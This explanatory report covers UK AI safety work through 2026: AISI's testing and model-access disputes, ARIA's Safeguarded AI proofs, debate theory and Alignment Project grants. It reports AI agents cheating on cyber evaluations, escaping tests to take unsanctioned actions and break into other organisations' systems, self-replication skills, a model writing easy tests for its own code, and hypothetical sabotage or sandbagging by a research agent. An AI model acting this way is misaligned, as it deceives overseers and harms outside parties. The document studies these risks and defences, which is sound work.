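This passes 50 per cent when p is only about 7 per cent. The measure makes sense if a model can keep trying unnoticed, but not if its first mistake would alert somebody. The models also struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last, and a copy that fails at either would not survive for long. The researchers concluded that no model they tested could credibly replicate itself in the real world, although several could do many of the tasks involved.

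Models also improved quickly at these parts, with their success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rising from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The government's announcement of the trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, stressed that these abilities had appeared only in controlled experiments and that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in AISI's tests.

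### Agents that left the test

On 21 July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. An agent cheats when it gets the right answer in a way the researchers did not intend. For instance, if the task is to break into a practice computer and find a secret code, the agent might instead find the code in a file that somebody left behind by accident. The automatic scorer would count this as a success and overestimate the model's skill at hacking. Researchers can catch such cases by reading the record of the run, but a single long run may involve thousands of commands.

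In some runs that month, agents also took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had by then admitted that its agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems.

A test of a dangerous ability can therefore be dangerous itself. Disconnecting the agents from the internet would reduce the danger, but many real jobs require a connection, and a sealed network gives a model a good clue that it is being tested. Testers can instead build an imitation of the internet, which is expensive and never complete, or allow a real connection and monitor it closely, which is also difficult. AISI has a team that tries to get past the systems frontier laboratories use to monitor their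 own agents, and it still considers several monitoring problems unsolved.

The July runs are still useful evidence about what agents tend to do, because AISI had not asked for the behaviour. Most cyber tests measure only what agents can do when told. But AISI can't reliably estimate how common the behaviour is from an accidental finding, and would need new tests to measure that.

### The autumn of 2026

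On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without giving it to AISI first. ITPro reported that it was the first Anthropic model AISI had not tested before release. AISI replied in a letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that Anthropic had given the model to no organisation outside the United States. AISI also said it was in daily contact with the company and had long-standing arrangements with the main developers. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

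Three weeks later, the problem also affected OpenAI. The White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from British testers until American officials finished their own review, according to a *Politico* report described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

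AISI regained its access to the latest models in October, after ministers spent weeks negotiating with the American government and the laboratories. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), announced on 12 October that AISI was testing these models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was cautious about how long this would last, saying that a country that relies on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

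### The dispute over legal powers

Critics argue that a tester without legal powers can do only what the companies allow. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by MPs on 18 November, praised AISI's work as "invaluable" but said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will provide a model before release, disclose incidents, or act when AISI's assessment differs from their own.

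Mythos 5.1 is an example of the first. A member of the House of Lords offered Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 in June as an example of the third. AISI had found ways around the model's safeguards before the launch, including some that might produce instructions for making dangerous substances, yet Anthropic released it "regardless" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the model in advance. Testers can get around almost any safeguard with enough effort, so the strength of this example depends on how much effort it took and whether Anthropic fixed the weaknesses before the launch. But even if AISI had thought the model too dangerous to release, it could not have stopped the launch.

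Dependence could also make a tester timid, since a company that dislikes a report can refuse to share its next model. The published record shows little sign of this, although outsiders cannot see what AISI chose to leave out. AISI reported the cheating and Mythos 5's misbehaviour while it still needed Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 soon afterwards, but it explained that no foreign organisation had the model, a reason that would apply to AISI whatever it had published.

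The strongest argument for the institute is its results. It has tested models from all the leading Western laboratories, often before release, and it did so years before any British law could have required it. Companies may also talk more openly to scientists than to an inspector who can fine them. AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. In July, it and its American counterpart found that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 was behind the leading American models in cyber ability.

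Ministers have changed their position on AI legislation more than once. In July 2025 Clark, a technology minister, promised AI legislation in answer to a question about compulsory testing (Clark 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). When another MP asked ten days later about legal powers for AISI, Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In October 2026 Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*).

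According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the MPs recommend an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could demand independent checks, pause risky training and block a release. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks are acceptable. Companies could then still treat AISI as a scientific partner, although they would probably be more guarded if its findings could lead to a ban.

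Such a law would not have solved September's problem. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it cannot order an American company to ignore the White House, and the company could decline to sell the model there. The committee itself notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the strongest models. A law would do more about the other two gaps, because a company that wanted British customers would have to report its incidents and could not overrule the public tester on its own.

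### More money and a warning

In its October Budget the government gave AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement did not specify how many years the money would cover. The Associated Press, in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, put the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's. That implies AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, so the new money would fund it for about two more years. The same Budget created a separate laboratory for biological threats, which will receive up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI gets none of this, but the arrangement makes the government, which employs AISI's testers, more dependent on the companies they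 test.

On 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI might outpace human oversight. They said companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without people had come "a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

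Their conclusion was more tentative. "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", they wrote, that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AISI can support the claim about safety techniques with its own tests, in which it has repeatedly got past safeguards. But tests of present models cannot settle the conclusion, because it is a forecast that depends on how fast both AI and the methods of controlling it improve.

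Burnham published the letter the next day and quoted its conclusion, including the uncertainty, to a committee of MPs. He said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would have four parts, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public must be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

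AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. Leaders would not sign the compact until their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Most of the leading laboratories are based in the United States, where President Trump has dismissed the need for guardrails. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and to work with AISI on the new standards, but he did not announce any power to make them do so.

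## ARIA's attempt to prove AI systems safe, from 2024

Since 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has paid for research into mathematically proving that an AI system will stay within set limits. Such a proof would be stronger than testing, because a model that has passed any number of tests may still fail the next one. The programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA has since shifted its focus to using AI to prove that software and other designs are correct, starting with cybersecurity.

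### How ARIA chooses what to fund

An Act of Parliament created ARIA, and the ministry that sponsors it also runs AISI. Amin and Wichers write in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that the idea for ARIA came from Dominic Cummings, an adviser to Boris Johnson. ARIA was modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency.

ARIA recruits programme directors and lets them choose a field, instead of having a panel rank proposals. The field should be important to society, neglected relative to its potential and ready for new people or money. The director then publishes a thesis, a document arguing for a particular programme, and invites applications. The programme has to meet three conditions: it should change what people think is possible or valuable, it could bring very large social and economic returns, and nobody else is likely to achieve it. A director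 can therefore back an idea that most reviewers would reject, but a mistake affects a whole programme instead of one grant.

Amin and Wichers found that ARIA had given more than £50 million to American technology companies and venture capital projects. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, said it was unclear how this benefited Britain. ARIA replied that over 80 per cent of its funding goes to teams based in Britain, and that its contracts with foreign organisations bring the benefits back to Britain. The objection applies less to Safeguarded AI than to ARIA as a whole, because British universities employ most of the researchers leading the programme's theory projects.

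The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as "davidad". Outside his programme, ARIA is one of the backers of AISI's Alignment Project, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues explained the idea behind the programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a guarantee that has three parts:

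- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks a certificate, which is a proof that the system's actions will satisfy the specification in the world model.

Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, just as a finished sudoku is easier to check than to solve. A powerful AI system could therefore search for the proof without anyone having to trust the system, because a small, simple program would reject a wrong proof.

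ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", which it described as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. An electricity company, for example, would get a controller for its grid, with a proof that the controller kept the voltage within limits, rather than direct access to a powerful general-purpose model. ARIA hoped to give AI the kind of numerical safety guarantee that people expect of nuclear power stations and airliners.

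### Proving a greenhouse heater safe

Suppose an AI system controls the heater in a greenhouse where the seedlings die above 30°C. Once a minute it reads the temperature, T, and turns the heater on if T is below 25°C and off otherwise.

In the world model, the air outside is at 10°C. Every minute the greenhouse loses a tenth of the difference between its own temperature and the temperature outside, and the heater adds 3 degrees if it is on. This gives:

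next T = T − 0.1 × (T − 10) + H = 0.9 × T + 1 + H

H is 3 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The specification is that T must be at most 30 at every reading.

Nobody can check every future minute separately. The certificate instead supplies an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. The invariant here is that T is at most 27. If the greenhouse starts at 20°C, the invariant is true at the start, and there are two cases to check:

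- If T is below 25, the heater is on, and the next T is below 0.9 × 25 + 4 = 26.5.
- If T is between 25 and 27, the heater is off, and the next T is at most 0.9 × 27 + 1 = 25.3.

In both cases T stays below 27, so it can never pass 30. The same invariant works if the model allows any outside temperature up to 15°C, since the two results become 27 and 25.8.

Suppose the heater's switch jams. At 25°C the controller sends the signal to turn the heater off, but it stays on and keeps adding 3 degrees a minute. The temperature rises to 26.5, 27.9, 29.1 and then 30.2, so the seedlings die in the fourth minute. The proof is still correct, but it covers only greenhouses whose heaters turn off when the controller signals them to.

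An engineer could add the jam to the model as a probability. If the chance of a jam on any one day is at most p, and the original proof covers all the other days, then:

P(overheating within a year) ≤ 365 × p

If p is one in 100,000, the greenhouse has at most a 0.37 per cent chance of overheating in a year. ARIA wanted this type of guarantee, but the figure for p has to come from testing real switches.

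### Who won the money

ARIA originally divided the programme into machine learning, applications, and tools for writing models and checking proofs. The tools required four kinds of work.

The theory teams are designing mathematical languages for world models and specifications. A model of a power grid may have to combine weather, which changes continuously and partly at random, with switches that are either on or off. Engineers usually describe these with different kinds of mathematics. Many of the teams use category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate and combine, to put such descriptions into a single model. ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's own *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded teams, 15 active and seven closed. Three of the 22 are led from the universities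 of Pisa and Tallinn. The closed projects include Vanessa Kosoy's on "learning-theoretic AI safety", which was closer to alignment than most of the others.

Mirco Giacobbe's team at the University of Birmingham works on certificates for systems that behave partly at random. Its supermartingale certificates give each possible state of a system a risk score, V. The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 in any state that breaks the specification. If no step raises the score on average, then:

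P(ever breaking the specification) ≤ V(starting state)

A greenhouse that started with a score of 0.001 would have at most a one in a thousand chance of overheating, however long it ran. An AI system can search for suitable scores, and the verifier only has to check that they meet these conditions.

The infrastructure teams are building software that lets many AI agents work on a large proof at once. To add a theorem to the shared database, an agent must supply a proof, which the software checks before storing the theorem. Other teams are designing ways for people to write specifications and review the agents' work. ARIA expected to spend £14.2 million on three to six teams across both kinds of work, and to decide after a year whether they should continue, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

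The fourth kind of work concerns social and political questions, such as who should decide how much risk is acceptable. ARIA funded six teams from fields including economics, law and philosophy.

ARIA planned to give the largest award, £18 million for machine learning, to one nonprofit organisation for work from early 2026 until the end of 2027. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, but it never chose a winner.

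### What ARIA dropped in 2025 and 2026

In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published in November, Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled the £18 million award. The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon produce most of the abilities he had meant to pay for, and that he would probably reject every application. When he mentioned this to a colleague shortly before the deadline, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call. Few public funders could have cancelled an award of this size so quickly, but teams had spent months preparing for a competition that ended without a winner.

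The second change came in 2026, when ARIA cancelled a planned call for applied projects in physical systems such as energy networks. It let existing projects finish and moved the money for applied work towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann allocates the £18 million to the tools. With the £14.2 million already meant for infrastructure and interfaces, this would put more than half of the programme's budget into tools. She says the direction changed because AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected and because countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

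ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the programme had assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had disproved this. The assumption mattered because a gatekeeper protects nobody from a model that people can use without it. ARIA says its core mission has not changed, and the same mathematics is still in use. However, the original programme was meant to control powerful AI systems, whereas the new one mainly uses them to make other technology safer. This can reduce the damage a misaligned model does, but it is further from alignment than the original plan.

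### The cybersecurity teams and the results so far

Cybersecurity suits the method because researchers have already proved that some important software is free of certain faults. Ammann's main example is HACMS, a DARPA programme run by Kathleen Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive. It used seL4, a verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do). Professional attackers tried for a long time to break into systems built this way, including a helicopter, but could not breach the verified parts.

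ARIA set aside £20 million to find out whether AI can make such work practical on a larger scale. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes plans for three to six "blue teams" with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. They have to build software ready for real use and prove its main security properties, working in eight-week stages. A separate red team attacks each system to find weaknesses that the proofs missed, because a program can satisfy its specification and still be insecure if nobody thought of a particular attack.

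By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, and it was still taking applications in November. A verified sandbox might have helped AISI, whose agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in summer 2026. It would stop an agent from escaping through a software bug, but not from misusing an internet connection that the testers had allowed.

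The programme's results by late 2026 were mostly research and preparation. Two of the theory leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April on how to combine certificates for the parts of a system into one for the whole. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA was still building and testing the toolkit. The cybersecurity projects were too new to have shown whether AI could verify large systems cheaply.

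### Is the world too complicated to model?

The most common objection is that nobody can write an adequate model of the physical world. A model of a greenhouse could leave out a jammed switch, a broken window or a gardener who lights a stove, and a model of a city could leave out far more. If an AI system talks to people, the model would also need to predict how they respond.

Ammann replies that a model does not have to be exact. It can use a range of values, as the greenhouse model does for outside temperatures up to 15°C, and allow for cases where the probabilities are unknown. She also wants software to compare the model's predictions with what happens. After the switch jammed, the model predicted a fall from 25°C to 23.5°C, but the temperature rose to 26.5°C. A monitor could detect this mismatch within a minute and cut the power, three minutes before the seedlings died.

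This reply works well for a greenhouse, where the danger is known and develops slowly. It is weaker if the monitor does not measure what goes wrong, or if the first sign of trouble is the disaster itself. Better AI provers can handle larger models, and AI may help to write those models, but a proof cannot establish that a model matches the world, so somebody still has to measure physical parts such as the switch.

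ARIA's move to cybersecurity avoids part of this problem. The rules of a programming language define what a program should do, so a model of software can be much more accurate than a model of a city. The program still runs on a physical chip, which may not behave as intended, and Ammann wants later projects to verify software and hardware together.

### Could the specification be wrong?

The greenhouse specification has a serious gap, because a controller that never turned the heater on would keep the temperature below 30°C and pass the verifier even if the seedlings froze. Adding a minimum temperature solves this, but many goals have no such simple formula. For example, nobody knows how to specify mathematically that a medical chatbot should give a frightened patient good advice.

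Ammann accepts that people will have to check the specifications and assumptions especially carefully as AI takes over the proofs. She wants tools that show them unexpected cases, such as the frozen greenhouse, before they approve a specification. These tools may catch many omissions, but they cannot prove that a list of requirements is complete. The teams working on social questions are meant to help when people disagree about what to specify.

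Dalrymple argues that proofs are harder to cheat than ordinary software tests because a proof must cover every case. This matters because a model in one of DeepMind's MONA experiments learned to write easy tests for its own programs. But if the model also writes the specification, it could write an easy one and prove that its program meets it. This objection becomes more pressing as AI gets better at writing proofs, because models could then produce many correct proofs based on inadequate specifications.

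### Will proofs become cheap enough?

Progress in AI does most to answer the objection that proofs take too much work. Proving software correct has historically become much harder as systems grow, so engineers have mostly reserved it for small, critical components such as seL4. AI systems can now write large programs and formal proofs of difficult mathematics problems. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs by itself, a job that would have taken a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

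That experiment involved writing code, not proving it correct. Software also changes constantly, and updating a verified program may require repairing its proof. ARIA's call for proposals treats affordable proofs of large systems as a hypothesis, which the eight projects are meant to test.

The method is meant to work without blind trust in the AI systems that write the proofs, but Ammann acknowledges that how much those systems can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She also leaves open whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

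## Debate theory and the Alignment Project grants, 2025 to 2026

ARIA's verifiers need a mathematical specification, which many useful questions lack. For such questions, AISI's alignment team has worked on the theory of debate, the form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Since July 2025, AISI has also run the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research outside AISI.

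### Settling a long calculation with one check

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the debate method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while they were at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving is now AISI's chief scientist. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, up to a limit. A human judge, who can know much less than either model, then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser, so each model can gain by exposing the other's mistakes.

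Suppose a bank account opened with £500 and has had 1,024 transactions since. Model A says the balance is now £2,310, model B says it is £2,290, and the judge has time to look at only one transaction. Both models first state the balance after transaction 512. If they agree on it, their disagreement must begin in the second half of the account's history, and if they differ, it must begin in the first. They then state the balance at the middle of that half, and so on. Each round halves the range, so after ten rounds they are arguing about a single transaction:

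- Both say that the balance before transaction 389 was £1,140.
- A says that it was £1,175 afterwards, and B says £1,155.

The judge looks up transaction 389, finds a deposit of £15 and declares B the winner. Wherever A put the false £20, one step had to be wrong, because A's balances start at the agreed £500 and end £20 too high. An account with a million transactions would take only ten more rounds. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debates in general as narrowing in this way to an easily verified claim.

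Irving and colleagues also used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing they require, to compare judging with and without debate. Without debate, a judge with limited time can settle only questions in the class NP, for which somebody can supply a proof short enough to check. With a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes.

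For example, a proof that White can force a win in a board game within 60 moves might have to include an answer to every possible reply by Black, which would make it too long for anyone to read. In a debate, one model plays White and the other plays Black, and the judge only has to see who won. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

The 2018 paper included a small experiment with handwritten digits in which the judge, an image classifier, received only a few pixels of each digit. When two debaters argued for different digits and chose which pixels to reveal, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. However, the debaters could not lie about the pixels, whereas a language model can produce false evidence.

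In 2024 a team led by Akbir Khan of University College London tested debate with language models. Two models read a story and argued about it before a judge who had not read it. Human judges picked the right answer out of two 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Google DeepMind researchers found in the same year that the benefit was less reliable when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate may therefore help mainly when the models have read something the judge hasn't, and less when they are only better at reasoning. The second case matters more for systems that are cleverer than their overseers.

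### When nobody can find the mistake

The result about PSPACE assumes perfect debaters, and for some problems perfect play would take more computing than anyone will ever have. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras tackled this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). If p is the probability that the judge accepts A's claim, they set the payoffs as follows:

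payoff to A = p

payoff to B = 1 − p

They proved that, for the problems their method covers, the debater with the correct answer can earn the larger payoff on average, even with limited computing time. A model trained by debating itself would then be rewarded for arguing for the truth.

A dishonest debater can still avoid being caught. In the bank example, B could work out every balance and so could always locate the disagreement. In other debates, B can sometimes tell that a conclusion is false but can't find the false step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

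Testing whether a number is prime is a standard example. Suppose A claims that 8,051 is prime and divides the claim into three: no number from 2 to 30 divides it, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. The ranges can stop at 89 because a number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The third claim is false, since 8,051 is 83 × 97, and B wins by pointing to that claim.

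Now suppose the number has 600 digits. A computer can quickly establish that such a number is not prime without finding its factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors if they are both very large. A divides the range into 100 parts and claims, for each part, that it contains no factor. B knows that at least one of these claims is false but has to guess which. If only one is false, B picks a true claim 99 times out of 100, and the debate then continues inside a part that contains no factor. A can win this way without knowing where the factor is either.

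### Prover-estimator debate

The same three researchers proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Model A, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. Model B, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, without having to say which one is false. A can then challenge one of the probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim. The models earn rewards in every round, and the judge checks a claim once it is simple enough.

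With the 600-digit number, B can give each of the 100 parts a 99 per cent chance of containing no factor. The expected number of false claims is then:

100 × (1 − 0.99) = 1

The judge therefore has no reason to accept that the number is prime. To win, A would have to show that one of B's estimates is badly wrong. But in 99 of the parts, B estimated 99 per cent and the right figure is 100, so A gains almost nothing by correcting the estimate. In the remaining part the right figure is 0, but A does not know which part that is, and revealing it would prove that B was right to doubt the conclusion.

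The proof relies on computational indistinguishability, an idea from cryptography that means nobody with a realistic amount of computing can tell two things apart. B's probabilities can be wrong as long as A can't tell them from correct ones. If A hides a false step again in the next round, B's probability is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. With 100 claims, the limit is one in 10,000.

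Roughly, the theorem guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as the opponent. That is a large improvement, because the obfuscated argument worked by requiring B to solve a far harder problem than any A had to solve.

The theorem's guarantee for an honest prover covers only claims that have a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small errors in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose the 600-digit number really is prime, so all 100 of A's claims are true, but B gives each of them a probability of 99 per cent. A again gains almost nothing by correcting any single estimate, and the judge rejects a true conclusion. A's argument is not stable, because all 100 claims must be right. Three independent witnesses to a car crash make a fairly stable argument, since it matters little whether each is 95 or 94 per cent reliable. For prime numbers, A could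 switch to a different proof, because mathematicians know short ones, but it is unclear how many other important questions have a stable argument.

The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the simplest claims right. If people share a prejudice about some small question, a debater can steer the argument towards that question. Like the earlier results, the theorem concerns the best strategies available to each side, which training may not find.

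*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. For any problem that debate can settle, that amount grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, much as the bank account example needed one more round each time the number of transactions doubled. This is encouraging for a company that wants a few people to oversee a great deal of AI work, provided that those people correctly judge the small part they read.

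### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what else would have to be true before a company could rely on the method. It imagines an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research and worries that the agent might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to be honest and continues the training while the agent is in use. The argument that this is safe depends on four claims:

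1. The agent has become good at debating.
2. An agent that is good at debating is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The work can tolerate some errors.

None of these is established. The first could fail if the agent deliberately avoided certain strategies during training, so that training never rewarded them. A test would then show only the debating skill the agent had been willing to learn. The company would need some guarantee that the agent had explored properly, and researchers do not yet know how to provide one.

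The second claim relies on debate theory. Prover-estimator debate, published a month after the sketch, strengthens the claim for questions with stable arguments but leaves it unsettled for other questions. Continued training is meant to support the third claim, but it can correct a lie only if somebody debates the answer containing it. An agent might also wait for one opportunity that matters more than all its previous answers.

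Whether the fourth claim is true depends on the job. If an agent lies in one answer out of 1,000, a project with 1,000 answers contains one lie on average. A research team that repeats its important experiments may well catch it. But if the question is whether it is safe to give the agent control of the company's computers, one lie could be enough to produce the wrong answer.

The sketch describes its argument as "not strong with current techniques" and says developers need much better methods before they can rely on alignment arguments. Its main use so far has been in planning, as the basis for the alignment part of AISI's research agenda.

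*Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes a broader objection to alignment safety cases, including earlier AISI sketches about cyberattacks and about controlling untrusted systems. In established industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a product's life to find and reduce hazards, starting while the design can still be changed. Alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify releasing a system that already exists. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which specifies how the company should train the agent before and during use. But the sketch starts from a single danger, sabotage by the agent, and a fuller safety case would also have to look for dangers that nobody considered when choosing the training method.

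### How the Alignment Project chose its grants

AISI could not work on all these problems itself. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with just over £15 million from the government and its partners. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier. AISI says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates, including complexity theory, cryptography, economics and cognitive science. AISI's earlier Challenge Fund, which covered subjects such as misuse and cyberattacks, had offered at most £200,000 per project, according to AISI's *Grants*. The Alignment Project offered £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing power and advice from AISI researchers.

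Any university, start-up, nonprofit or independent team in the world could apply. AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: a proposal had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team had to look capable of carrying it out. Applicants had six weeks to submit a short proposal, and AISI planned to tell them the outcome a week after the deadline. It gave each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", who spent four weeks helping the team improve its full application. The sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the full applications.

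This help probably reduces the advantage that universities with large grant offices have, which Allen and Taufer worried about in the United States. Other rules are harder on small teams and theorists. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, and only after the researchers report on agreed milestones. An independent group therefore has to find its first month's salaries elsewhere, and a mathematician may struggle to set milestones for a proof in advance.

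The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and in February 2026 announced grants to 60, so at most 7.5 per cent of the applications succeeded. By then new partners had raised the total to £27 million. That gives an average of:

£27 million / 60 = £450,000 per project

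An equal split of the ELSA project's €10 million would have given each of its 26 founding members about €385,000 over three years.

### Who received them

The 60 projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI and the recipients have published details of the following eight:

| Researchers | Country | Subject |
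|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | United States | Economics of rules, incentives and information for AI systems |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | United States | More predictable training |
| Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | United States | A mathematical model of how training causes misalignment |
| John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | United States | Data needed for agents to reflect people's real preferences |
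| LawZero | Canada | An AI system whose reasoning people can inspect |
| Linglong Kong (Amii) | Canada | Correcting misaligned behaviour by training a model during use |
| Bei Jiang (Amii) | Canada | Statistics of rare failures |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping (ELLIS Institute Tübingen) | Germany | Evaluation awareness |

Two more grants went to researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto. Of these ten projects, five are Canadian, four American and one German. Institutions choose which grants to publicise, so the other 50 may have a very different mix of countries, and the lack of British projects among the ten does not mean that British researchers did badly.

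The American grants fit AISI's wish to attract people from other disciplines. Bergemann and Morris are economists known for work on how information affects incentives. Part of their project concerns "memory design", which is possible because a developer can make an AI system, unlike a human employee, forget things. For instance, a company might have an AI negotiator forget a client's highest acceptable price after a deal, so that it cannot use the figure against that client later.

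Silverstein and Ganguli, at Stanford, are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Ordinary optimisers can produce good models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford researchers are using one whose results follow a known probability distribution to find out whether it can steer training away from misaligned solutions. Van Roy, also at Stanford, is working on two grants, one on how training produces a dangerous system and one on learning what people actually prefer, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

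The fund is British but pays professors at three of the richest universities in the world. The argument for this is that few people can do the work and that published results are available to everyone, including AISI. The disadvantage is that the money does less to build up British research groups that could apply for later grants or advise future governments.

Foreign partners pay for some of the projects abroad. According to Amii (2026), a research institute in Alberta, a Canadian programme funds its two researchers and the two in Toronto. Each Amii project receives $165,000, presumably in Canadian dollars, for one year with the option of a second, which is far below the fund's average. The Tübingen grant is larger and pays for five full-time researchers for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026).

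### Company money in a public fund

At the launch, the UK government invited companies to contribute grants, computing power or investment in start-ups. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which is 21 per cent of the total and enough to fund about 12 average projects.

OpenAI sells the kind of systems these researchers study, so it has an interest in which questions they ask. It might prefer a project that could produce a cheap fix for its models to one that could show they are unsafe to release. The trade magazine Capacity reported the donation under a headline mentioning "questions over digital sovereignty" (*OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project*, 2026).

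OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more projects that have already been vetted. This is believable because AISI had published its priorities and set its deadline for full applications months before it announced OpenAI's support. OpenAI also says that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders should try ideas that do not fit any company's plans. Researchers need to explore other methods in case today's alignment methods fail on more capable systems.

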